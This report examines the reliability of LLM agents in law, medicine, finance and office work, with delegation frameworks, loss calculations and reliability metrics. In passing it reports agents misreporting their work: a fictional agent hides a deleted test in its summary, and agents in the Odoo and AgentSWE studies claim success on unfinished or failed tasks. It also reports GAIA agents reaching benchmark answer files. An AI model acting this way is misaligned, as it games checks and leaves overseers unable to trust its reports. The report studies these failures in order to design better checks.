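# Reliability of LLM agents outside software engineering: hallucination, explainability and bias

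## What an LLM agent is, and why software was the first field to use it widely

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions, summarize documents and write code. An LLM agent is an LLM that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps. It can run a program, query a patient record or send a message, and each of these actions is a tool call. Unlike a chatbot's answer, which a person must act on before it has any effect, a tool call takes effect when the agent makes it.

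Software developers were the first to use agents in large numbers. Hospitals, law firms, banks, employers and public offices now have to decide how much of their work they can hand over to them. Brohi, Mastoi and colleagues (2025), in *A Research Landscape of Agentic AI and Large Language Models*, reviewed 84 sources and listed misinformation, bias and poor explainability among the problems that agents inherit from language models. Programmers face these problems too, but their working habits, most of them older than language models, help them catch many of an agent's errors quickly and undo many of the rest.

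### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. A person states a goal, and the software around the model passes it to the model with a list of available tools. The model produces a plan and a first tool call. The software carries out the call and returns the result, which the model uses to produce the next call. The loop continues until the model reports the task as complete or the run reaches a limit on time or cost. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) defines an agent in much the same way and includes human permission in the loop, so the software can pause for approval before a sensitive call. Each tool can have its own setting, from free use through case-by-case approval to a complete ban.

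*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a system of four parts: the model, the software around it (which engineers call the harness), the environment the agent acts on, and the person or institution that delegates the work. A model needs access to other systems to do much damage, and with broad credentials even a weak one can do a lot. A bank buying an agent can therefore learn very little about the system it will run from a test score for the model alone.

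### One bug fix, from request to merged change

According to Trent's *Agentic AI* (2026), a coding agent usually takes an issue (a written report of a fault), starts an isolated environment, changes the files, runs the tests and opens a pull request (a proposal to merge the changes into the main version of the program). The example below is fictitious, but its steps are ordinary.

An online shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more. A customer complains about paying for delivery on an order of exactly $50, and a developer files an issue and assigns it to the agent as its goal. The agent's plan is to find the delivery rule, reproduce the fault, correct it and check the result. Its first tool call searches the shop's code for the word "delivery", and the result is a list of three files. In the most likely one, the agent finds a line that waives the fee when the total is greater than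 50, but the line should say "50 or greater". Before changing it, the agent writes a few lines of code, called a test, that put an order of exactly $50 through the program and check that the fee is zero. The test fails, as expected, because the fault is still there.

A good agent now needs one more edit. Suppose instead that it blunders at every stage.

Its first correction calls a function named `orderTotal`, which does not exist in this shop's code, although many other shops have one. The compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, rejects the change and identifies the line with the error. The error message goes back into the loop as the result of the tool call, and the agent looks up the right name without taking up any person's time. However, the compiler checks only that the pieces of code fit together, so it would also accept a version that charged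 every customer $500 for delivery.

The second correction compiles, but it alters a comparison that the shop's loyalty scheme also uses, so customers would now reach the gold tier one point early. A test that somebody wrote years ago for the loyalty scheme fails, and the agent has to find a narrower fix. The test detects the error because its author specified the expected behaviour, but tests can't detect errors in cases that nobody thought of.

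While rerunning the tests, the agent empties the table of orders to start afresh. It is working in a sandbox, a disposable copy of the program with sample data and no connection to the real shop. The sandbox keeps the mistake from affecting real customers but does not detect it. The agent can discard the copy and start another.

The tests now pass, and the agent opens its pull request with a summary of its work. The summary leaves out that the agent also deleted a slow test. Version control, which stores every successive state of the code, still shows the deletion because it compares the old and new files line by line (programmers call this comparison a diff). Zhu and Cai would count the work as verifiable because the evidence is independent of the model's own account.

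A colleague reads the diff, has the deleted test put back, and notices that the agent's code compares the total after vouchers with $50, while the shop meant the total before vouchers. Every test passes, but the rule is wrong because the marketing manager's intention wasn't recorded in any file. The agent corrects the code, the colleague approves the change, and the fix becomes part of the main version.

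Two days later, the team learns that the new version overcharges customers who order in Canadian dollars. They reinstall the previous version within minutes. This rollback restores the program, but the customers who overpaid still need refunds. Developers seem well aware of this limit. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines a public collection of coding-agent loops, 36% of which include human approval, mostly for actions that are destructive, touch a live system, spend money or reach outside parties.

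Review by a colleague is the part of the arrangement that takes the most effort. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that after firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. So reviewers were finding things to correct, and they had become a bottleneck. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same change appeared in repositories without agents, so agents are probably not the cause, and the developers who worked with agents tested slightly more than before. The two studies may disagree only because their samples differ a good deal.

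Automatic checks also let people delegate work that they could not do themselves. Anthropic analyzed seven months of sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and counted a session as successful only if there was verifiable evidence, such as passing tests or committed work. On coding tasks, people from every major occupation succeeded at nearly the same rate as software engineers. An accountant who cannot read the code can still see whether the tests pass. Few tasks in law or medicine come with a check that a layperson can use so easily.

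### Four ways to go wrong

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as the invented function name described earlier. Outside software, a familiar example is a legal research tool that cites a judgment no court ever gave. Agents also have their own kind of hallucination, which is an error about the state of the system they work in. For example, a clinic's agent tries to cancel an appointment and the cancellation fails, but the agent treats the slot as free and gives it to someone else.

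The person reading a chatbot's answer is the last check on it, and a fairly good one if they know the subject. Brohi and colleagues use the example of a traveler who wants to fly from Dubai to London next month, with at least three sunny days, for no more than £500. If the forecast is wrong, a chatbot only gives the traveler a poor suggestion, while an agent with booking rights buys the ticket. The agent also bases its next step on the false forecast, so the hotel booking is wrong too.

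An agent is reliable if it does a task correctly time after time, even when conditions change slightly, and if its failures are predictable and do limited harm. A pharmacy agent that processes repeat prescriptions without error for a month, then reads one doctor's abbreviation for "every other day" as "every day", is not reliable in this sense, even if its average accuracy is high. Reliability is harder to achieve on longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes twenty steps without a mistake in about 67% of cases. A coding agent can still be useful at this rate because it can fail the tests four times and merge only the fifth attempt, but a dosage instruction that goes straight to the patient must be right the first time.

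An agent is biased if it systematically treats groups of people differently in ways the task does not justify. For example, a recruiting agent might rank applicants with foreign-sounding names below equally qualified applicants. If the agent only drafts the ranking, a recruiter can reread the applications and overrule it, but if it also sends the rejections, it turns applicants away before anyone has compared them. Each rejection may look reasonable by itself, so even a careful reading of individual cases can miss the pattern.

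Explainability is how far people can learn why a system reached a particular decision. Suppose a bank's agent declines a loan and the applicant asks why. The model will readily write a well-worded reason, but it may not be the one that produced the refusal. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it gives the actual reason. The shop could largely ignore this problem because the delivery fee was either right or wrong, however the agent arrived at its edit. Readers of an advisory text can also judge its argument on its merits. The loan applicant, however, has only the refusal and cannot contest it without knowing what it was based on.

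All of this is more pressing because people increasingly cannot read everything their agents produce before it takes effect. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output.

### What agents are doing, and where

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives the most detailed public picture of agents at work. The study took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the interface that other companies use to build products on Claude, and used Claude to classify each call. Nearly half were for software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce followed, each with no more than a few percent. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard,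 such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer.

These numbers are reassuring, and Anthropic says so with reservations. They cover one provider over a few months in late 2025 and early 2026. The classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound, although customers may also review results later in systems that Anthropic cannot observe. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests or simulations. The share with human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex ones, contrary to the hope that oversight would increase with difficulty.

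A hospital or law firm most needs to know how many cases end in something irreversible, and the 0.8% figure, which is still about 8,000 calls in the sample, is a poor guide to that. Anthropic sampled single calls and could not join them into whole tasks, so long coding sessions with many small edits weigh heavily in the totals. An agent that consults twenty records and then sends one letter makes only one irreversible call in twenty-one, but it makes one in every case it handles.

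The use of agents is now spreading beyond programming, from a small base. OpenAI's agent Codex, originally a coding tool, had more than five million weekly users by June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Roughly a fifth were knowledge workers other than developers, and this group was growing more than three times as fast as the developers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and academics, found that software work still made up the largest share of tasks. Among legal staff at OpenAI's business customers, the average user generated only 1.9% of their output in Codex and the rest in the chatbot ChatGPT. Codex still accounted for 17.6% of the legal staff's combined output, because a small number of them used it heavily. Inside OpenAI, which the study describes as an unusually favorable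 setting, Codex's share of output in departments such as legal and recruiting rose from almost nothing in January to about 20% in early April and about 75% within another month. Users are also giving agents larger tasks. The share of individual users who handed over at least one job that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6%.

Much of the office work is mundane. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* covers 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 with Cowork, the company's agent for general office tasks. The largest category was business processes and operations, such as pulling scattered updates together. People also seem to supervise this kind of agent more closely than a coding agent. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork, and a single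 human prompt in Claude Code. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 technologists by the programmers' site Stack Overflow, in which 82% worried about the accuracy and security of agents, and most organizations still limited how far agents could act alone.

Anthropic leaves open whether other fields will follow the same path as software, where people can run the code and see whether it works. In law, medicine and finance, checking an agent's output may take a lot of effort. Before granting an agent any permissions, a hospital, law firm or bank therefore needs to decide what it will use in place of the compiler, tests, sandbox, diff, reviewing colleague and rollback, and who will pay for the parts that need an expert.

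## Deciding whether a task can be given to an agent

Whether a task can be given to an agent depends more on the task than on the industry, since an agent could safely take over some hospital tasks now, while some tasks at a software company should stay with its engineers. Three questions settle most cases: how soon and how easily would somebody notice an error, could they undo it, and who would it harm? If an agent books the wrong meeting room, the people who turn up notice at once and can fix the booking in a few clicks, and the firm that chose the agent loses ten minutes of its own staff's time. If it deletes an allergy from a patient's record, years may pass before anyone notices, and the first sign may be the patient's allergic reaction.

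In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list eleven characteristics of a task that matter for delegation, including how hard it is to verify the outcome and how far the effects can be reversed. They expect that in critical work, the cost of close monitoring may make an agent more expensive than a person. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, tells firms to consider how much error a field can tolerate, and notes that a change is harder to reverse once it has set off further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that cheaper computing lowers the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result depends on experienced people's time and rises steeply where feedback comes late.

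Neither Tomašev and colleagues' list nor IMDA's includes who bears the loss from a mistake, but this affects how hard anyone will look for mistakes. A shop that overcharges customers hears from them and has to refund them. An employer that rejects a good applicant loses little that it can see, so it has little reason to look for such mistakes.

IMDA describes how Dayos, a firm that automates office systems, sorted its own IT requests. For each type of request, the firm asked how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as diagnosing a failed connection between two systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining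 10%, which include security changes and the release of new software to live systems. IMDA's framework gives no error rates for this arrangement, so the example doesn't show how well the sorting works.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), argued that AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to verify, a gap Wei calls the asymmetry of verification. For other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, checking the answer is about as much work as producing it. Some answers take longer to check than to produce. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in five seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

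Wei turns this into a "verifier's law": the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the results are to check. The ideal task has five properties. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and the check ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties.

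The law is a rule of thumb, since nobody has measured the proportion. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. But Wei also points out that hard-to-check benchmarks are unlikely to become popular, so there are few cases that could have counted against the law. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, makes much the same prediction and adds that progress on tasks without a check depends on skill carrying over from other tasks. People who expect better models to remove the obstacles in legal work or medicine are largely assuming that this will happen.

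For a law firm or a hospital, the most useful point in Wei's essay is that preparation can make a task easier to check. A competition mathematics problem becomes trivial to check once someone has the answer key, and code becomes easy to check once someone has written good tests. This moves the work of checking earlier, and perhaps to someone else. Alperen Keles, a programmer whose writing Wei recommends, warns that two people would probably not write the same tests for one system. The reason a task is hard to check also matters. A reader commenting on the online post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* expects AI to automate tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than tasks that are hard to check for other reasons. A long clinical trial, for example, is expensive but ends with an answer, while two good editors may never agree on which obituary is better.

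### A coding agent in a business system

Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, tested whether a coding agent could do office work, most of which already happens in software. They used Odoo, a program that companies use to run sales, stock, manufacturing, purchasing and personnel from one database (an enterprise resource planning system, or ERP). In it they set up a fictional company with products, price lists, suppliers and delivery times. The agent received login details, a workspace, short examples of five kinds of record, and a command line where it could write and run its own code. It had no full manual, so it had to explore the system by querying it.

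Each task came with a goal, constraints and a rulebook. In one task, one customer needs 40 ergonomic chairs within 7 days for at most $12,000, and another needs 30 within 10 days for at most $9,000. The agent has to divide the stock between them and have the remaining chairs made. It must keep a gross margin of at least 25% and purchasing costs as low as possible, and it may not raise the list price. Afterwards, a separate program hidden from the agent compared the database with the correct result to check whether the agent had met the constraints, found the cheapest plan, followed the rulebook and linked its records, so that a purchase order, for example, points to the sale it serves.

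On ten easy scenarios, such as creating an order for one or two customers or choosing the cheapest supplier, the agent reliably scored above 80% with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 20 scenarios ranging from easy to very hard, with at least five decisions and five constraints at the difficult end. Performance worsened as the number of constraints grew. At medium difficulty the plans were workable but cost more than necessary, and on the hardest scenarios the agent no longer kept to the constraints at all. GPT-5 often planned as well as Claude or better, but it made more mistakes in its calls to Odoo and scored lower. A person without a computer would also have failed some of the harder tasks.

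In one of the failed tasks, the agent was required to order only from American vendors. Odoo has a field for each supplier's country, but the agent's code ignored it and searched the company names for words such as "American", "Northern" and "Catalyst". That search would accept a Toronto company called Northern Fittings and reject an Ohio company called Miller & Sons.

In the other task, the agent had to scrap some LED boards with condensation damage. It reasoned that boards with water damage must be in a fridge, so it searched Odoo for a storage location with that name. There was none, so the agent concluded that somebody had already thrown the boards away, when they were in the warehouse with all the others.

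In both cases the code ran. If the agent had misspelled a field name, Odoo would have returned an error message, and the agent could have corrected the name on its next pass. But the rule about American vendors existed only in the instructions, so Odoo could not check the orders against it. An empty list is also a valid search result, so it did not trigger an error. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded. Ivanov and colleagues suspect this is partly because models trained on code, where the goal is usually to run and pass the tests, learn to treat a script that runs as a finished job.

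Both models date from 2025, so the scores are out of date. Two of the researchers have since built a larger test, *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026), with 300 Odoo tasks and newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents followed all the rules in 25.9% of trials and found the best possible plan in 17.4%. These averages pool strong and weak models, including agents that had to use the screen with mouse and keyboard, so the best combinations of model and interface did better. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which covers different tasks in customer management, found strict success rates between 64% and 84%.

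Models newer than those of 2025 still make silent errors. *OfficePrism* (2026), published in November, describes an agent that was supposed to switch off a user's automatic e-mail reply. It picked the right account, called the right tool and reported success, citing the time of the update as evidence. But it had stored text where the program expected a yes or a no, and the program reads any text as a yes, so the replies kept going out.

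An agent's action can look acceptable on its own but break a rule set earlier in the workflow. A 20% discount may be normal, for instance, unless a manager set a 10% limit for the campaign a week earlier. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) tested two ways of catching such violations. A checker that examined actions one at a time flagged 9% of the violations, and one that reconstructed the workflow up to that point flagged 96%. A company that reviews each of its agent's actions separately could therefore miss most of these violations while believing that it had reviewed everything.

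### What an unnoticed error costs

The answers to the three questions can go into a rough calculation. For one task,

expected undetected loss = error rate × share of errors missed × cost of a missed error.

In this invented example, an agent gets 5% of its tasks wrong, whether it is changing code or paying suppliers. Tests and review miss 5% of the faulty code changes, and each one they miss costs $500 on average. The average loss is 0.05 × 0.05 × $500, or $1.25 per change. In the accounts department, the existing checks miss 70% of the wrong payments, because a plausible amount sent to the wrong company looks like any other payment. Each missed payment costs $20,000, so the average loss is 0.05 × 0.70 × $20,000, or $700 per payment. This is 560 times the loss per code change, although the agent's error rate is the same.

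A better model lowers only the error rate. To reduce the loss on payments to $1.25 through a better model alone, the firm would need one that makes no more than one error in 11,200 payments. The firm can reduce the loss faster in other ways. If a clerk compares the bank details with the contract and catches nine in ten of the errors that now slip through, the loss falls to $70. This check is worthwhile as long as it costs less than $630 per payment. If the firm lets the agent pay out no more than $200 by itself, the loss on those payments falls to at most $7, provided that a missed error costs no more than the payment.

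A fair decision also requires comparing the agent with whoever does the work now. If the clerks get 1% of payments wrong and the checks miss the same share of their errors as of the agent's, the firm loses $140 per payment now, so the agent would have to save $560 elsewhere to break even. If the clerks get 8% wrong, missed errors cost the firm $1,120 per payment, and the agent is an improvement even without a new check.

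The formula treats errors as independent, but an agent that misreads a rule may apply the misreading to every payment that month. The share of errors missed is also the hardest of the three numbers to find, because missed errors go unrecorded. A firm can estimate it by having an expert fully recheck a random sample, or by planting known errors and counting how many are found.

The result also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose a bank's agent wrongly refuses 5% of loan applicants, and 90% of these errors are never discovered. Each undiscovered error costs the bank $300 in lost profit and the applicant $10,000, because the applicant has to borrow elsewhere on worse terms. The expected loss per application is $13.50 for the bank and $450 for the applicant. If the bank counts only its own losses, it will conclude that a $20 check of each application is too expensive.

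### Six tasks compared

The table applies the three questions to a code change and five tasks from other fields. The answers describe typical cases, and local law or a good checking system can change them.

| Task | How soon and how cheaply would someone notice an error? | Could they undo it? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code change | In minutes and almost for free, if a test covers the case; otherwise when users complain | The program, yes; payments or leaked data, no | Mostly the firm, sometimes its customers |
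| Tax return | Wrong sums at once; a wrongly claimed deduction perhaps years later, in an audit | Usually, with a corrected return, though interest and penalties may remain | The taxpayer |
| Legal brief | An invented case in minutes, if someone looks it up; a missing argument only if a good lawyer reads closely | Easily before filing; after a judgment, at best through an appeal | The client, and the lawyer if the court imposes a penalty |
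| Prescription | A dangerous dose at once, if software checks it; a plausible but wrong drug perhaps only through symptoms | Until the patient takes it; the harm may be permanent | The patient |
| Loan decision | A bad loan after months of missed payments; a wrongful refusal hardly ever | On appeal, though the house may have gone to another buyer | The refused applicant, or the bank if it lends to the wrong person |
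| Shortlist of job applicants | Hardly ever, because the employer never sees the rejected people at work | Until someone else has the job | The rejected applicant, and less visibly the employer |

Nearly every row contains both an error that is easy to catch and one that is not. This suggests dividing a task before deciding whether to give it to an agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose a systematic way to do this, which *DelegateEval* (2026) summarizes as a rule that whoever delegates a task should keep splitting it until each part has a reliable check. In a legal brief, one part would be confirming that every cited case exists and contains the quoted words, which a junior employee or a simple program can do. The choice of arguments would stay with a lawyer, at least until someone finds a way to check it that takes less work than making it.

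*AI legal advice is driving lawyers bananas* (Axios, 2026) reports that courts sanctioned many lawyers for filing AI-written documents with false information, and that the practice has since declined. Judges and opposing lawyers caught the false citations because they can look citations up and have a reason to do so.

Splitting helps much less with the loan and the shortlist. A bank can count how many of its borrowers fail to repay, but it can't see whether the people it refused would have repaid. An agent could reject good applicants for years while the available figures looked excellent. In both tasks, the person harmed by an error usually can't tell that an error was made.

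### Why software came first

Agents may be further ahead in software for several reasons, and whether a hospital or bank should wait to use them depends on which reason is correct. If agents succeed in software because programmers can catch their errors, a better model will not be enough elsewhere, and the hospital or bank will have to build its own checks. If other professions are just slower to adopt new tools, training courses and a little time will be enough.

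Failures by coding agents also support the case for giving agents work that is easy to check. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build other agents to a specification, with only a limited set of example cases to test them on. The agents they built fitted those examples but failed on requirements that the examples left out. Some of the code looked complete but did nothing when it ran, and the coding agents claimed to have finished work that their own records showed was unfinished. These failures match those in the Odoo study, even though programming is the agents' own field. Zhu and Cai add that when an agent writes its own tests, the tests can share its mistaken assumptions. So coding agents owe much of their good record to thorough tests that someone else wrote, and they do worse on code without such tests.

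A related explanation is how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. With code, the grader can be a program. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes software as "somewhat the exception rather than the rule" because checking legal work, for example, takes a qualified practitioner.

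Both explanations concern checking, but they apply to different work. A developer needs a grader only for practice tasks, which it can design to have known answers. A user has to check real work, and nobody knows the right answer in advance. Rana and Ivanov needed about 40 hours with ten ERP specialists to produce 29 patterns of work, from which their software generated all 300 Odoo tasks, each with a proven best solution. A developer could train a model on thousands of such tasks. A purchasing manager using that model would get better plans, but would still need a way to tell which ones were bad.

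*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) estimates how suitable each job in the United States is for reinforcement learning. Language models scored 17,951 tasks on eight criteria, such as how clearly someone can verify the result and how cheaply a developer can simulate the setting. Computing jobs had the highest group average, at 56 out of 100, but office and administrative jobs were close behind at 53. Payroll clerks scored 75, tax preparers 71 and credit checkers about the same. If training is the main reason agents do well at some tasks, they should soon become good at this work. However, the index measures suitability for training, not whether an applicant refused credit could discover a mistake.

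Programmers may also lead because they tried agents first, since they build these tools and do not mind using a command line. More than a year ago, Bloomberg Law surveyed more than 750 lawyers for *Agentic AI, the Next Big Thing, Still Unknown to Many Lawyers* (2025). Over half did not know what an AI agent was, and about 5% had used one at work. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) studied a small company that programs industrial robots and found that results improved as the engineers learned to use the agent and adapted it to their work. It also found that experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows that people are also using Claude Code for more than coding, with writing and data analysis growing from about 10% to 20% of sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

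Habit probably explains much of the delay, but not the court sanctions, because those lawyers had already adopted AI. They had skipped a check that their profession leaves to the individual, whereas a programmer's tests often run automatically.

Another argument, from Anthropic, is that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". In its study of agent autonomy, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. Better models alone should have caused a jump with each release, but the increase was smooth, so users were probably also learning to trust the tool. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic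 also cites the evaluator METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

This is decent evidence about programming. But as Anthropic points out, METR's figure comes from tests without real consequences and measures how long a person would need, so it is not directly comparable with the agent's working time. The longest stretches of agent work also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because many new users had arrived. The 50% success rate is a bigger problem in fields where no tests reject the failed half of an agent's attempts, so an overhang in software is weak evidence of one in medicine.

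On current evidence, training best explains why the models are so good at code, and early adoption explains some of the timing. For an organization choosing tasks, ease of checking matters most, because it affects how many of the remaining errors are caught.

Experiments could test this ranking. A company could give all its payroll clerks the same agent, and give a random half of them an automatic check on its output. If checking is the bottleneck, the clerks with the check should delegate more and let fewer errors through. To measure the effect of training, the company could compare a model before and after it has practiced on automatically graded payroll tasks, keeping the clerks and checks the same. If unfamiliarity is the obstacle, results should improve as the clerks gain months of practice, even with the same model and checks. Fares and Herbold recommend following users over time for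 a similar reason. To test for the overhang, the company could let the agent act without approval in a random sample of low-risk cases, then have experts fully recheck both these and the supervised cases. If the unsupervised cases contain no more errors than the supervised ones, the approvals were unnecessary.

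## Measuring how dependable an agent is at the work it will do

The error rate in the loss formula is an average, so it doesn't show whether an agent keeps failing on the same cases or could fail on any of them. Suppose an airline tests two agents on refund requests, and both decide 90% of them correctly. The first has a 10% chance of failing on any request, so it may approve a refund on Monday and refuse an identical one on Tuesday. The second fails only on requests for bookings made through travel agencies, and it always fails on those. The airline can use the second agent and send travel-agency bookings to its staff, but if it used the first, staff would have to check every request.

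### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures bring out the difference. Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

and a test reports the average over all its tasks. For the erratic agent, p is 0.9 on every request. For the steady agent, it is 1 on nine-tenths of the requests and 0 on the others.

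| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

A software team can retry until its tests pass, so it might prefer the erratic agent. Pass^k matters more for the airline, even though the airline decides each request only once. If eight passengers make the same claim, the erratic agent has a 57% chance of giving at least one of them a wrong answer.

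The last row shows outcome consistency, a measure from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). For each task it is (2p − 1)², where p is now the share of runs that succeeded. The result is 1 if all the runs end the same way and 0 if half of them fail. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result, and was corrected after four readers independently spotted the mistake, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The corrected formula still overstates consistency slightly when there are few runs. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, because five runs often agree by luck.

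A highly consistent agent can still perform badly. An agent that fails every task on every attempt has a perfect consistency score, and the steady agent would turn down the same travel-agency customers every time they asked.

### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge whether a system is dependable. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set time under set conditions. This definition is hard to apply to an agent, which may encounter any web page, tool or instruction. It is also unclear whether an agent has failed when it reaches the right result by breaking a rule. The group therefore proposes measures, each scored from 0 to 1, of four qualities that recur across the older industries: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

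Consistency applies to an agent's actions and costs as well as its outcomes. One measure compares how often the agent uses each type of action from run to run, and another compares the order of the actions. An auditor who has to reconstruct decisions will care about both, while an advertising team looking for new ideas may prefer variety. A third measure tracks how much the cost varies, since it is hard to budget for an agent that makes 3 tool calls on one run and 47 on another run of the same task.

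Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1.

The group changes conditions by making tools fail, supplying data in another format, or rewording the user's request. If an agent gets 80% of tasks right normally and 68% after rewording, its robustness to wording is 68/80, or 0.85.

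Predictability depends on the confidence an agent states after each task. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the agent is right. To calculate it, the researchers group the tasks by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination of errors (unrelated to discrimination against people) is how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence.

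An agent can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose two agents each enter 100 invoices and get 70 right. One states 70% confidence on every invoice, so its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is no help in finding the 30 wrong entries. The other states 90% on the invoices it gets right and 60% on the ones it gets wrong. Its calibration is only 0.75, since it is badly overconfident about its mistakes, but its discrimination is perfect. A clerk who checks everything below 75% will find all 30. The group also combines the two qualities in one number, the Brier score:

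Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent with 70% confidence throughout scores 0.79, and the agent that separates its errors scores 0.885.

Safety, in the group's narrow sense, depends on how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm this could do:

safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations.

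A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. A violation counts even if nothing goes wrong. For example, an airline's agent that skips the identity check commits a violation even if the caller is the real customer, because the next caller may not be. A hospital's agent that sends one patient's record to another patient in 1% of its tasks and otherwise behaves perfectly would have a safety score of 0.99. Because an agent can score this high despite serious violations, the group leaves safety out of the overall reliability score, which is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score, and recommends treating it as a separate condition that an agent must meet.

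### What the Princeton tests found

The group tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo of early 2024 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models). The 165 tasks from GAIA require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded each task in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

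Both benchmarks needed repairs. Of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 contained errors such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions, so the group used only the other 26. On GAIA, the agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers, and in many cases they went directly to a website that hosts them. The group blocked access to the folder and the website before publishing its final results.

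Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents that could solve a task often failed on some runs. They tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

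Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, but some did much worse when a request was reworded. This is a problem for a public office, where applicants describe similar situations in different ways. The newest models broke fewer rules than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination of errors improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. On Princeton's dashboard, which combines the two benchmarks, the most accurate agent gets 80.0% of tasks right and has a discrimination score of 0.54, where chance would give 0.5. The least accurate agent gets 16.7% right and scores 0.57.

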